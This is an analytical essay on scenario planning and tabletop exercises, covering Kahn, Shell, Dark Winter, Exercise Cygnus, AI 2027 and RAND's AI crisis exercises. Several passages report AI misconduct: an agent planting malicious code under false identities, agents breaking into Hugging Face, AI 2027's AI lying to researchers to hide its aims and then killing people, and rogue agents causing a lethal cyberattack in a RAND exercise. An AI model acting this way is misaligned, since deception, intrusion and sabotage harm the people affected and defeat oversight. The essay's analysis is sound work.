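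Next, the planners turn each combination into a dated story. In one, a student makes a dangerous virus with a cheap machine in 2034, a hospital notices three odd cases in March 2035, and the government must choose whether to warn its neighbours. That choice is a branching point, and the planners can write a separate continuation for each option. Dates help the planners find and fix contradictions, such as a vaccine that arrives in 2035 from a factory that opens in 2037.

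Finally, the planners state that the scenarios are not forecasts and look for measures that would help in several of them. The disclaimer lets them include improbable events without defending a probability, but it also makes it hard to show that they were wrong. Choosing only two forces also leaves out many possible futures, since ten forces that could each go either way would give 1,024 combinations.

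### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

The strategist Herman Kahn developed the scenario technique at RAND in the 1950s, borrowing its name from the film industry. In *Expanding technosecurity culture*, Weber explains that nuclear planners needed it because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and nobody could run an experiment to see how one would go. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn worked through first and second strikes with little regard for how likely they were, and planned for survival after hundreds of millions of deaths. He argued that too little imagination had usually done more harm than too much, in reply to those who feared he would get lost in bizarre improbabilities.

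Weber credits Kahn with making nuclear deterrence something people could debate in terms of particular choices, but she also points out that he gave up a normal scientific standard, because nobody can repeat an imagined war to check the result. A scenario can reveal that a plan depends on a telephone line that the first bomb would cut, but it is not evidence that the bomb will fall. Writing more scenarios does not help if they all share an assumption. Nearly all of RAND's, for example, began with a surprise attack on the United States.

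In the early 1970s Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Shell, used scenarios differently, separating what was uncertain from what recent events had made nearly inevitable. Demand for oil was rising fast, American wells had little spare capacity, and some Gulf states had no reason to pump more because they could not usefully spend the money. Wack's team concluded that the price would probably jump, though they could not say exactly when, and presented managers with scenarios of a crisis before it came. In October 1973 Arab producers began an embargo, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

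Shell's experience became the standard argument for scenario planning, but it is weak evidence that imagining improbable futures is useful. Wack had good evidence that a shortage was coming, so he was acting on a probable future. He also wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that an earlier set of scenarios, which only laid out the uncertainties, had been little use to managers. Even after the better ones, he judged that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres really acted on them. The account also comes from an insider describing a success after the fact, and there is no comparable record of companies whose scenarios misled them.

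### Premediation and the failure of imagination

After the attacks of September 2001, the American media scholar Richard Grusin noticed that news organisations and film studios had begun to depict many possible disasters and wars before they happened. He called this premediation. In the months before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American television showed the coming war in so many versions that its start could hardly surprise anyone. Grusin distinguished this from prediction because the broadcasters needed only to show enough versions that no event would again catch the audience wholly unprepared, whether or not any particular version proved right.

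The Dutch political scientist Marieke de Goede extended the idea from media to security agencies. In *Beyond risk* (2008), she argues that officials use the language of risk, but premediation goes beyond it because the events they imagine have no record of frequencies. She thinks this deliberate imagining feeds desire as well as anxiety. She also considers the choice of which futures to imagine political, because it makes some present decisions easier to defend than others. For example, an agency that writes twenty scenarios about foreign bombers and none about a failing power grid has partly decided how to spend its budget before anyone discusses probabilities.

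The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the attacks had revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and it called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Some officials had in fact thought of aircraft being used as weapons, although people often quote the phrase "failure of imagination" as if nobody had. The Commission criticised agencies for not applying their usual method of guarding against surprise attack to this danger. They should have worked out how such an attack might begin, identified the signs that would come first, collected intelligence on those signs, and put defences in place. Imagination is only the start of that method, and the remaining steps connect the imagined scenario to evidence.

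European governments also paid for fictional scenarios. Weber describes FESTOS, a European Union security research project that wrote short stories about unlikely events with severe effects, or "wild cards". In one, an eleven-year-old girl runs into her parents' farmhouse after a swarm of artificial insects has stung her. Weber objects that such stories increase the general sense of threat and steer governments towards surveillance technology and away from addressing causes such as poverty. Her best example is that more money for security research led to more laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, and so to more places where a pathogen could escape or be stolen. It is harder to establish that scenarios have made whole societies more fearful, because real attacks happened in the same years.

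### The most dangerous plausible story

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, applied the Commission's finding to artificial intelligence. Her article, published in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), begins with two incidents from the preceding weeks. An AI agent from Anthropic had tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using false identities to deceive a person into running it. A group of OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and taken more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible.

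Neither incident caused serious harm, and Easterly thinks that makes them dangerously easy to dismiss. She proposes that the US government convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents and near misses, ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is, and decide what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. One senior White House official would receive it and have the authority to order more tests or an emergency response.

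Asking what to do if the worst story were true resembles the one percent doctrine, but the council would also weigh the evidence, so it would not have to treat the story as certain. Suppose each week's story has a 1 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is true over a year is about 41 per cent, so ignoring them all would be reckless. But the council would also hear about 99 false stories for every true one. It could reasonably make a telephone call or run an extra test for each story, but not close a data centre each time.

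Easterly supports her proposal with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed warnings. She acknowledges that not every warning deserves drastic action. But examples chosen because a disaster followed cannot show how often similar warnings were not followed by one, which the council would need to know to set its threshold. It could start to find out by recording its weekly stories and checking them later.

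### Imagining an event and judging its likelihood

Psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning on election night and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group was more inclined to expect the outcome it had imagined, though neither had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll published this in 1978 with a second study, in which people who pictured a good season for a college football team became more optimistic about it, again without new information.

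Imagining an event can also affect what people do. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some householders in Arizona heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second. In 1985 Cialdini and other colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it after imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely after trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Officials may therefore underrate a danger because nobody can describe it vividly.

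The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how added detail affects professionals' forecasts. In July 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion followed by the suspension. The second estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

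People commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure, although it is part of the first. When they asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. A planner could test a scenario the same way by asking in how many of 100 possible futures each step occurs.

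In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how working through scenarios affects people's judgment. He had experts and others consider different futures for Canada, including the separation of Quebec, and work through how each could come about. As they did so, they found more and more of the futures likely, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, contradicted themselves most because they took each new story seriously, though he had expected them to gain the most from the exercise. His results suggest that people who use scenarios should check that their probabilities still add up.

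Another useful check is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario. For example, a smallpox plot might require a group to obtain a sample, keep it alive, grow enough of it, bring it into the country and release it. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is about 17 per cent, so the plot will probably fail even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

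Critics can also misuse this calculation. If 70 per cent is the chance of each step considered separately, and the same skills that get a group through one step get it through the others, the chance of the whole plot could be close to 70 per cent. Even if a particular plot is improbable, the disaster it leads to may not be, because there may be other ways to reach it. If a failed plot still leaves a 20 per cent chance of a release by some other route, the total rises from 17 to 33 per cent.

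### The case of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Its five writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems take over programming and then AI research, and by the end of the year they far exceed human abilities. The difference between the story and its ending became important in the argument over the scenario.

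At the branching point, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its real aims. The news leaks, and a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. In one ending, the company continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it goes back to a less capable system and solves the problem in time, but a small group of technology executives and American officials gains control of the world.

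The team wrote the first version by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are staged discussions among people playing decision makers, and on comments from more than 100 readers. This process led them to the disastrous ending, which they say they had not been aiming for. They then wrote the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome. The disastrous ending is therefore better evidence of what the team expected.

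Most scenario writers say they are not making predictions, but Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed to be accurate, though they also called the task impossible and their story one of many possible futures. At publication, 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. A year with a 15 per cent chance can be the most likely one even though the event will probably happen in some other year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

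The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, and Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo testified to a United States Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

Critics questioned the scenario's dates and its modelling. *My AI predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicted much slower progress. One reply was that the scenario's writers also expected the main events after 2027. A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised a forecasting model behind the scenario, in which the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many fit into 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the model predicts that AI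 will complete tasks of any length within about four years, whatever it can do at the start. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that people disagree strongly about this kind of acceleration and that it can change the forecast greatly. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

Because the scenario included dates and figures, its authors could also score it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The original figure depended on how they averaged, since counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores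 and data centre construction, and that AI had sped up researchers by only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. In reply, the scenario's side pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since passed the forecast.

The authors' expectations moved later and then earlier again:

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest single year for AGI, with medians from 2028 to 2035 |
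| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moves to about 2030 |
| April 2026 | His median for an "automated coder", which a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers, moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The forecasts become slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the best human research team, will probably arrive in 2027 |

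The rows use different milestones, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size. The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November revision, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relied mainly on METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This made the objection that AI was doing little for researchers largely out of date.

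The same evidence counts against their forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. In the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027, but this estimate relies on a part of the model that its builders had thought improbable. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The evidence therefore supports an early date more strongly than any particular month.

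The group had also become more openly concerned with policy. In 2025 they said their scenario was not a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that their next one called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and in November they urged an industry-wide pause. Forecasters can properly act on what they expect, but readers now need to assess the forecast separately from the plan when deciding whether to support a pause.

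### Pairing storytellers with underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that some people write scenarios of AI disasters and others judge how probable they are. They note that nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. They also warn against what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. They sort disasters into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known only to God. Writing a scenario moves a disaster out of the last group, so that insurance underwriters can begin to price it.

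The model for these scenarios is an exercise that the American government already runs under its terrorism insurance programme. Officials asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carried about ten kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The details of this fictional attack let each company check which of its customers were in the affected area.

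Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a regular procedure for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a revised measure of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
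6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

In the simplest calculation, if underwriters expect one disaster of a given kind every 200 years, with an average loss of $10 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Someone who counts only past events would estimate zero if no such disaster had happened yet.

Keeping the underwriters independent is sensible, because writers tend to believe their own plots, but it may not be enough. Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" stories, full of causes and possible remedies, and a single added cause misled the forecasters in Istanbul, who were independent professionals. The agency could guard against this by asking one group of underwriters about the detailed story and another about the general kind of disaster. If the detailed story gets the higher probability, the estimates are inconsistent, because the general kind of disaster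 includes the detailed one.

The estimates also depend on how the agency groups events. The chance of a bomb at that corner of Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, so it is more useful to estimate the chance of a wider class of events, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities. If two classes overlap, adding their losses counts some disasters twice. Fire insurers can correct their estimates using claims, but underwriters pricing an AI catastrophe would have few or none to use.

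### Planning without a date

In April 2026, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked planners to rely less on numerical forecasts of AGI. Their review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted under their direction, examined the main forecasting methods and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating human labour only by 2116, a gap of 69 years between answers to two similar questions. An analysis of 95 older predictions had found that experts did no better than other people.

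In their review, Sarma and colleagues still trust the general direction of AGI forecasts, because surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates. They give specific dates little weight and advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. The review recommends building expertise and testing capacity that would be useful on any timetable, and identifying signs that would prompt a review of the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research.

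They also warn that a forecast can change what it describes. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and became a target because every manufacturer feared falling behind it. A scenario about a race to build AI could similarly speed up the race, or frighten governments into stopping it. In either case, comparing the original forecast with later events would not be a clean test of its accuracy.

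Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that preparing too much has drawbacks, including rules that favour large companies and research that never gets done. Their advice is strongest for measures that are cheap and useful in many futures. It is less convincing where they say that it matters little in practice whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. A government that needs three years to train people to test AI systems would be ready by 2030 but not by 2027. Sarma and colleagues themselves accept that, on the shortest timetables, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

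## Exercises that act out a catastrophe

Unlike readers of a written scenario, the people playing decision makers in a tabletop exercise have to choose what to do, with limited time and information. Governments use these exercises to test plans for emergencies that have never happened and to persuade officials that preparing for them deserves money. The two uses can conflict, because an exercise may be most persuasive when the players cannot succeed.

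### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers first decide what to test, for example whether a regional health authority's hospitals could cope with a cyberattack. For that test, they write a scenario that sets how many hospitals lose their computers, for how long, and what still works. They then assign roles. Some players keep their own jobs, others become ministers or police chiefs, and members of the organising team, called controllers, play everyone else.

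The controllers release new information on a timetable. For example, at nine o'clock the players learn that two hospitals have lost their patient records. At half past nine a controller playing a journalist asks whether anyone has died, and at ten the players learn from a memo that a third hospital has lost its laboratory system. Each of these updates, called "injects", should force a decision, such as where to send ambulances, before the players know everything they would like to. In some exercises the controllers change later events to reflect the players' decisions, while in others the events stay the same whatever the players do.

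Afterwards the players discuss what went wrong, and the organisers write an after-action report listing the problems. A good report also names who should fix each one and by when. The health authority might learn, for example, that two hospitals had each planned to send their patients to the other.

That would be a real discovery, because the plans exist outside the game. But an exercise, like a written scenario, is not evidence that its disaster is likely or would be as large as the organisers assumed.

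### A nuclear explosion in Long Beach

*Security and the Future* (Anderson, 2010) examines a RAND exercise on the aftermath of a nuclear explosion in Long Beach, California, on 14 March 2005. In 2006 RAND's Charles Meade and Roger Molander published an analysis of such an attack, in which terrorists explode a ten-kiloton bomb in a shipping container. They estimated that about 60,000 people might die from the blast or radiation poisoning, six million might try to leave the Los Angeles area, and early losses could exceed $1 trillion.

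According to Anderson, an exercise turns an explosion that has not happened into something officials can work with, and it does so in three steps. The organisers first name a type of event, which turns a general worry about nuclear terrorism into a definite threat. They then stage it in phases, from the explosion through the spreading crisis to the response and recovery, so that officials can see where they might intervene. Finally, the players act out the consequences. Someone playing a port official might have to decide whether to close every other port on the coast, and while deciding, they treat the explosion as a practical problem rather than a remote possibility.

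Anderson argues that this process can create insecurity as well as security, because the imagined danger leads to further security measures. His account explains well how an exercise gains influence. It also implies that an exercise doesn't have to be realistic to be influential, since the same three steps would work for a bomb that no terrorist could build.

### Dark Winter

In the late 1990s a group of American scientists and security specialists argued that the country was unprepared for a biological attack. They worried most about smallpox, although they did not think an attack was likely. Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who had led the campaign to eradicate the disease, said that "the likelihood of an attack is small", but that it would be "a real catastrophe", as the sociologist Lakoff quotes him in *Unprepared*. Many security officials were unconvinced. To change their minds,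 Henderson's centre at Johns Hopkins University and several partners staged the Dark Winter exercise at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001.

In the simulated National Security Council, former senator Sam Nunn played the president, James Woolsey played the director of the CIA, a job he had once held, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Lakoff reports that the organisers chose the players partly because current officials would find their conclusions credible. Unlike most of RAND's Cold War games, the exercise had no team playing the enemy, so the players faced only the disease and their own country's weaknesses.

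In the scenario, terrorists secretly release smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. The players did not know this when they first met. The script, *Dark Winter* (2001) by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, shows what the controllers told them in briefings, memos and news reports at three meetings.

| Date in the scenario | Reported cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
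|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2002 | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000 | 1,000, of them 200 from the vaccine | None |

At the first meeting, advisers offered three ways of rationing the vaccine, which would leave 8.9 million, 6.1 million or 1.4 million doses. The players chose to vaccinate people who had been in contact with patients, along with health and public safety workers in the affected states. They also chose to tell the public everything, and they set aside doses for the armed forces because Iraqi troops were massing on the border with Kuwait.

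By the second meeting, two people had died in a riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and other countries were closing their borders to Americans. The fictional governor of Texas then stopped travel from Oklahoma, and the players argued about whether the president should take control of the National Guard. At the third meeting, advisers warned that there could be 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February, though the figures were marked "highly speculative" on the slide. A memo reported a "highly credible" claim by an Iraqi defector that Iraq was behind the attack. The exercise ended soon after anonymous letters arrived threatening more attacks. According to Lakoff, no decision open to the players could have averted the disaster.

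### Ten new infections from every case

The most disputed assumption was that each infected person would infect ten others. The designers had studied 34 European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973. Lakoff says they took their rate from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate. In a paper summarised in CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), they said they had not meant their assumptions as definitive predictions. But the players heard in their first briefing that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 people.

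The infection rate largely determines the size of the disaster. If 3,000 people are infected and each patient infects ten others, the third round of new infections reaches 3 million people, the figure in the advisers' warning. If each patient infects only two others, it reaches 24,000. Michael Lane, a former head of the American government's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients had rarely infected more than two or three people, partly because they were usually too ill to leave their beds by the time they became contagious.

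*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) later reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first patients typically infected two people each, but 12 in outbreaks that spread mainly in hospitals. The typical figure was five when doctors failed to recognise the first case and one when they recognised it. Health workers controlled all 30 of the outbreaks that had detailed records, mostly by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

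This evidence makes ten a defensible figure for the first round of an attack on a country whose doctors had never seen smallpox, but it is a poor figure for later rounds, when people are looking for the disease. In one of the outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues reviewed, the first-round rate was 11, but the outbreak ended after three rounds with 134 cases. A constant rate of 11, starting from one patient, would have produced 1,464 cases. Dark Winter's defenders can answer that fewer people are immune today, and that 3,000 simultaneous infections might overwhelm the health workers who trace contacts. That could justify a rate above two, but it does not show that a rate of ten would last for three rounds.

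In *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, the anthropologist Barrett (2006) thinks the designers also ignored the main lesson of the Yugoslav outbreak. The people of Kosovo, most of them Albanian, made up 5 per cent of the country's population but 71 per cent of its cases. They had fewer and worse clinics than other Yugoslavs, and up to 30 per cent were unvaccinated. The man who brought the virus home infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household. Barrett argues that a story about a terrorist attack drew attention away from the ordinary health services that determine how far a disease spreads. The criticism is only partly fair, because the players did learn that American hospitals had almost no spare capacity.

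### From the hearing room to the clinic

Several players described the exercise to Congress. John Hamre, who directed one of the organising institutions, introduced a video of the simulated epidemic and warned that it felt "too real". The committee's chairman said afterwards that he had asked his staff how the government got control of the disease, and they told him it never did. Keating called it astonishing that the country had no vaccine for such an attack.

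This testimony mixed facts with assumptions. The government did have only about 15 million doses of vaccine, which anyone could have confirmed without an exercise. But the exercise's designers had arranged the failure to stop the epidemic, and a member of Congress watching the video could not easily tell the assumption from the fact.

After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine. On 13 December 2002 the White House announced a campaign to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, then up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and then offer the vaccine to other adults. In the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an expert committee called the decision extraordinary because the disease no longer existed and the vaccine had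 known risks.

The armed forces had vaccinated more than 450,000 people against smallpox by June 2003. The civilian campaign reached only about 40,000, or 8 per cent of its first target. In 2005 a team led by Christine Casey reported 100 serious medical events among 37,901 civilian volunteers, including three deaths and 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or the tissue around it. Earlier experience with the vaccine had not led the team to expect the heart problems. Some of the illnesses and deaths may have had other causes. Because no outbreak occurred, the campaign did not prevent any cases of smallpox.

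Dark Winter's contribution to the campaign is hard to judge. Barrett writes that the briefings won support for the campaign, but his only source is SourceWatch, a public wiki. Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had mentioned Dark Winter several times. Nunn had also told Congress that emergency workers would need vaccination well before an attack. But other events may have contributed too, since someone had posted real anthrax to American offices in October 2001 and the government was preparing for war with Iraq. The same National Academies report on the campaign adds that officials never fully explained why they chose smallpox or set targets so much higher than their vaccine advisers had first proposed.

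Dark Winter gave better support to stockpiling vaccine than to vaccinating healthy people in advance. Stored vaccine harms nobody until doctors use it, so a smaller chance of an attack can justify stockpiling. By March 2002 the government had ordered 209 million doses of new vaccine.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

The British government held a three-day exercise called Cygnus in October 2016, with about 950 participants from ministries, the health service, local authorities and prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, before any vaccine was available. Up to half the population would fall ill, and planners expected between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

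The organisers concluded in 2017 that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. They also found that social care could not expand quickly enough to take patients whom hospitals needed to discharge. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2021 that the government had fully dealt with only eight of the lessons by June 2020. Officials had put off some of the work because their staff were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

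Some of the follow-up to Cygnus was useful. Civil servants drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic and used the draft to write the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Social care was much less ready. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many of them untested. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so care providers had little chance to press for the work that had not been done.

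Even if ministers had acted on all 22 lessons, they would have been poorly prepared for part of what followed. The organisers started the exercise in week seven, so it did not test whether the government could stop the disease early on. A smaller exercise that year, called Alice, dealt with a coronavirus and raised the need for contact tracing and quarantine. In 2024 the official inquiry into the pandemic found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus identified a real weakness in social care, but its scenario also kept attention on influenza.

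### RAND's artificial intelligence crises

RAND has since applied the method to AI. Its *Infinite Potential* series reports on "Day After AGI" exercises, including one about a crisis called Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and another about one called Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

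| Exercise | Invented crisis | What participants wanted | What the scenario had fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs (October 2025) | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it | Ways to identify an attacker quickly, backup systems for infrastructure, a response plan | Nobody knows the attacker at first, and the agents have spread worldwide by the second turn |
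| Viral Uplift, ten runs with 119 participants (April 2026) | A virus created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to build similar weapons | Above all, better disease surveillance and early warning | AI can already produce such a virus, and the release has happened |
| European sessions, three runs (July 2026) | Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. A freely downloadable rival with few safeguards then appears | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent testing of models, faster cooperation between countries | The government depends on the developer's own risk assessment, then loses what leverage it had |

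In Robot Insurgency, for example, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and play the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. An expert briefs them and a facilitator leads the discussion. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

Players who did not know who had attacked them wanted to find out because the answer would change their response. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States might have to move forces to prevent a Chinese attack elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI agents were responsible, the United States would urgently need China's help to lock down networks. It could not easily do both, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, which is evidence of the same problem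 outside the exercise.

The players looked for measures that would work no matter who the attacker was, such as stronger defences for power and water systems and plans to disable dangerous robots. In the second turn they wanted to counterattack, with options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for research into what a rogue AI might want, but they needed it largely because the designers had made the agents silent. Smith and colleagues report that 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and that only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current or former government officials, so the results are limited evidence of what a real National Security Council would do.

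In Viral Uplift, participants had to judge whether AI strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups that might misuse them. The exercise could not settle either question, because its designers had assumed that AI could produce the virus. But the participants' top priority, better disease surveillance, does not depend on that assumption, since it would also help in a natural pandemic.

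In each European session, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet, and they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding to it. How the officials behaved supports Shamir and colleagues' case for agreeing on thresholds in advance. Shamir and colleagues may well be right about independent testing of AI models too, but the players concluded it was needed in a scenario where the government had no other reliable way to assess the danger.

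### Whether practice improves real responses

Research on the effects of exercises relies heavily on participants' self-reports. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of exercises for health emergencies. Participants generally reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards, but researchers had rarely checked whether they performed better in a real emergency. Skryabina's team later studied health staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, and found that those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because staff who felt better prepared may not have been.

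The Manchester bombing also shows how organisations can fail to learn from a good exercise. A year earlier, the emergency services had rehearsed a terrorist attack in an exercise called Winchester Accord. During the exercise, the police officer in charge of the early response was overloaded, and communication with the fire service broke down. Both problems recurred on the night of the bombing, and firefighters reached the arena more than two hours late. The public inquiry found that the services had not learned the lessons of the exercise. In 2006, Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy had described the same pattern in American emergency services, where failures of command and communication recurred in successive after-action reports.

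There is stronger evidence that role-play can predict how people will behave. In a study published in 2002, Kesten Green gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, with the identities disguised, and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. People who used their judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, roughly the same as guessing, and experts in game theory were right 37 per cent of the time. When participants acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that a government could use a well-designed exercise to learn something about how its ministers would argue with state governors. It gives no reason to trust an exercise on how fast a virus spreads, because that does not depend on what the players think.

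### Conviction and knowledge

Critics of Dark Winter complain that it left influential people certain of something they had not learned. In *America's bioterror bugaboo*, the microbiologist Richard Ebright told Orent that it produced "shock and awe" among officials and led to disastrous policies. Tara O'Toole, who helped design Dark Winter, later helped create a second smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, which assumed a much lower infection rate. But its scenario began with an al-Qaeda offshoot releasing dried smallpox in eight countries. The biodefence expert Milton Leitenberg objected that al-Qaeda could not grow viruses, and that no known weapons programme, even the Soviet one, had worked with dried smallpox.

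Stephen Morse, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, answered that such exercises are "teaching tools" that alerted a complacent country to a real threat. The organisers' page, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, also describes the exercise as a training resource and its modelling inputs as fictional. This defence is reasonable for a class of health officials who know which numbers are invented, but weaker for a video shown to Congress in support of new spending, because teachers are responsible for whether what they teach is true.

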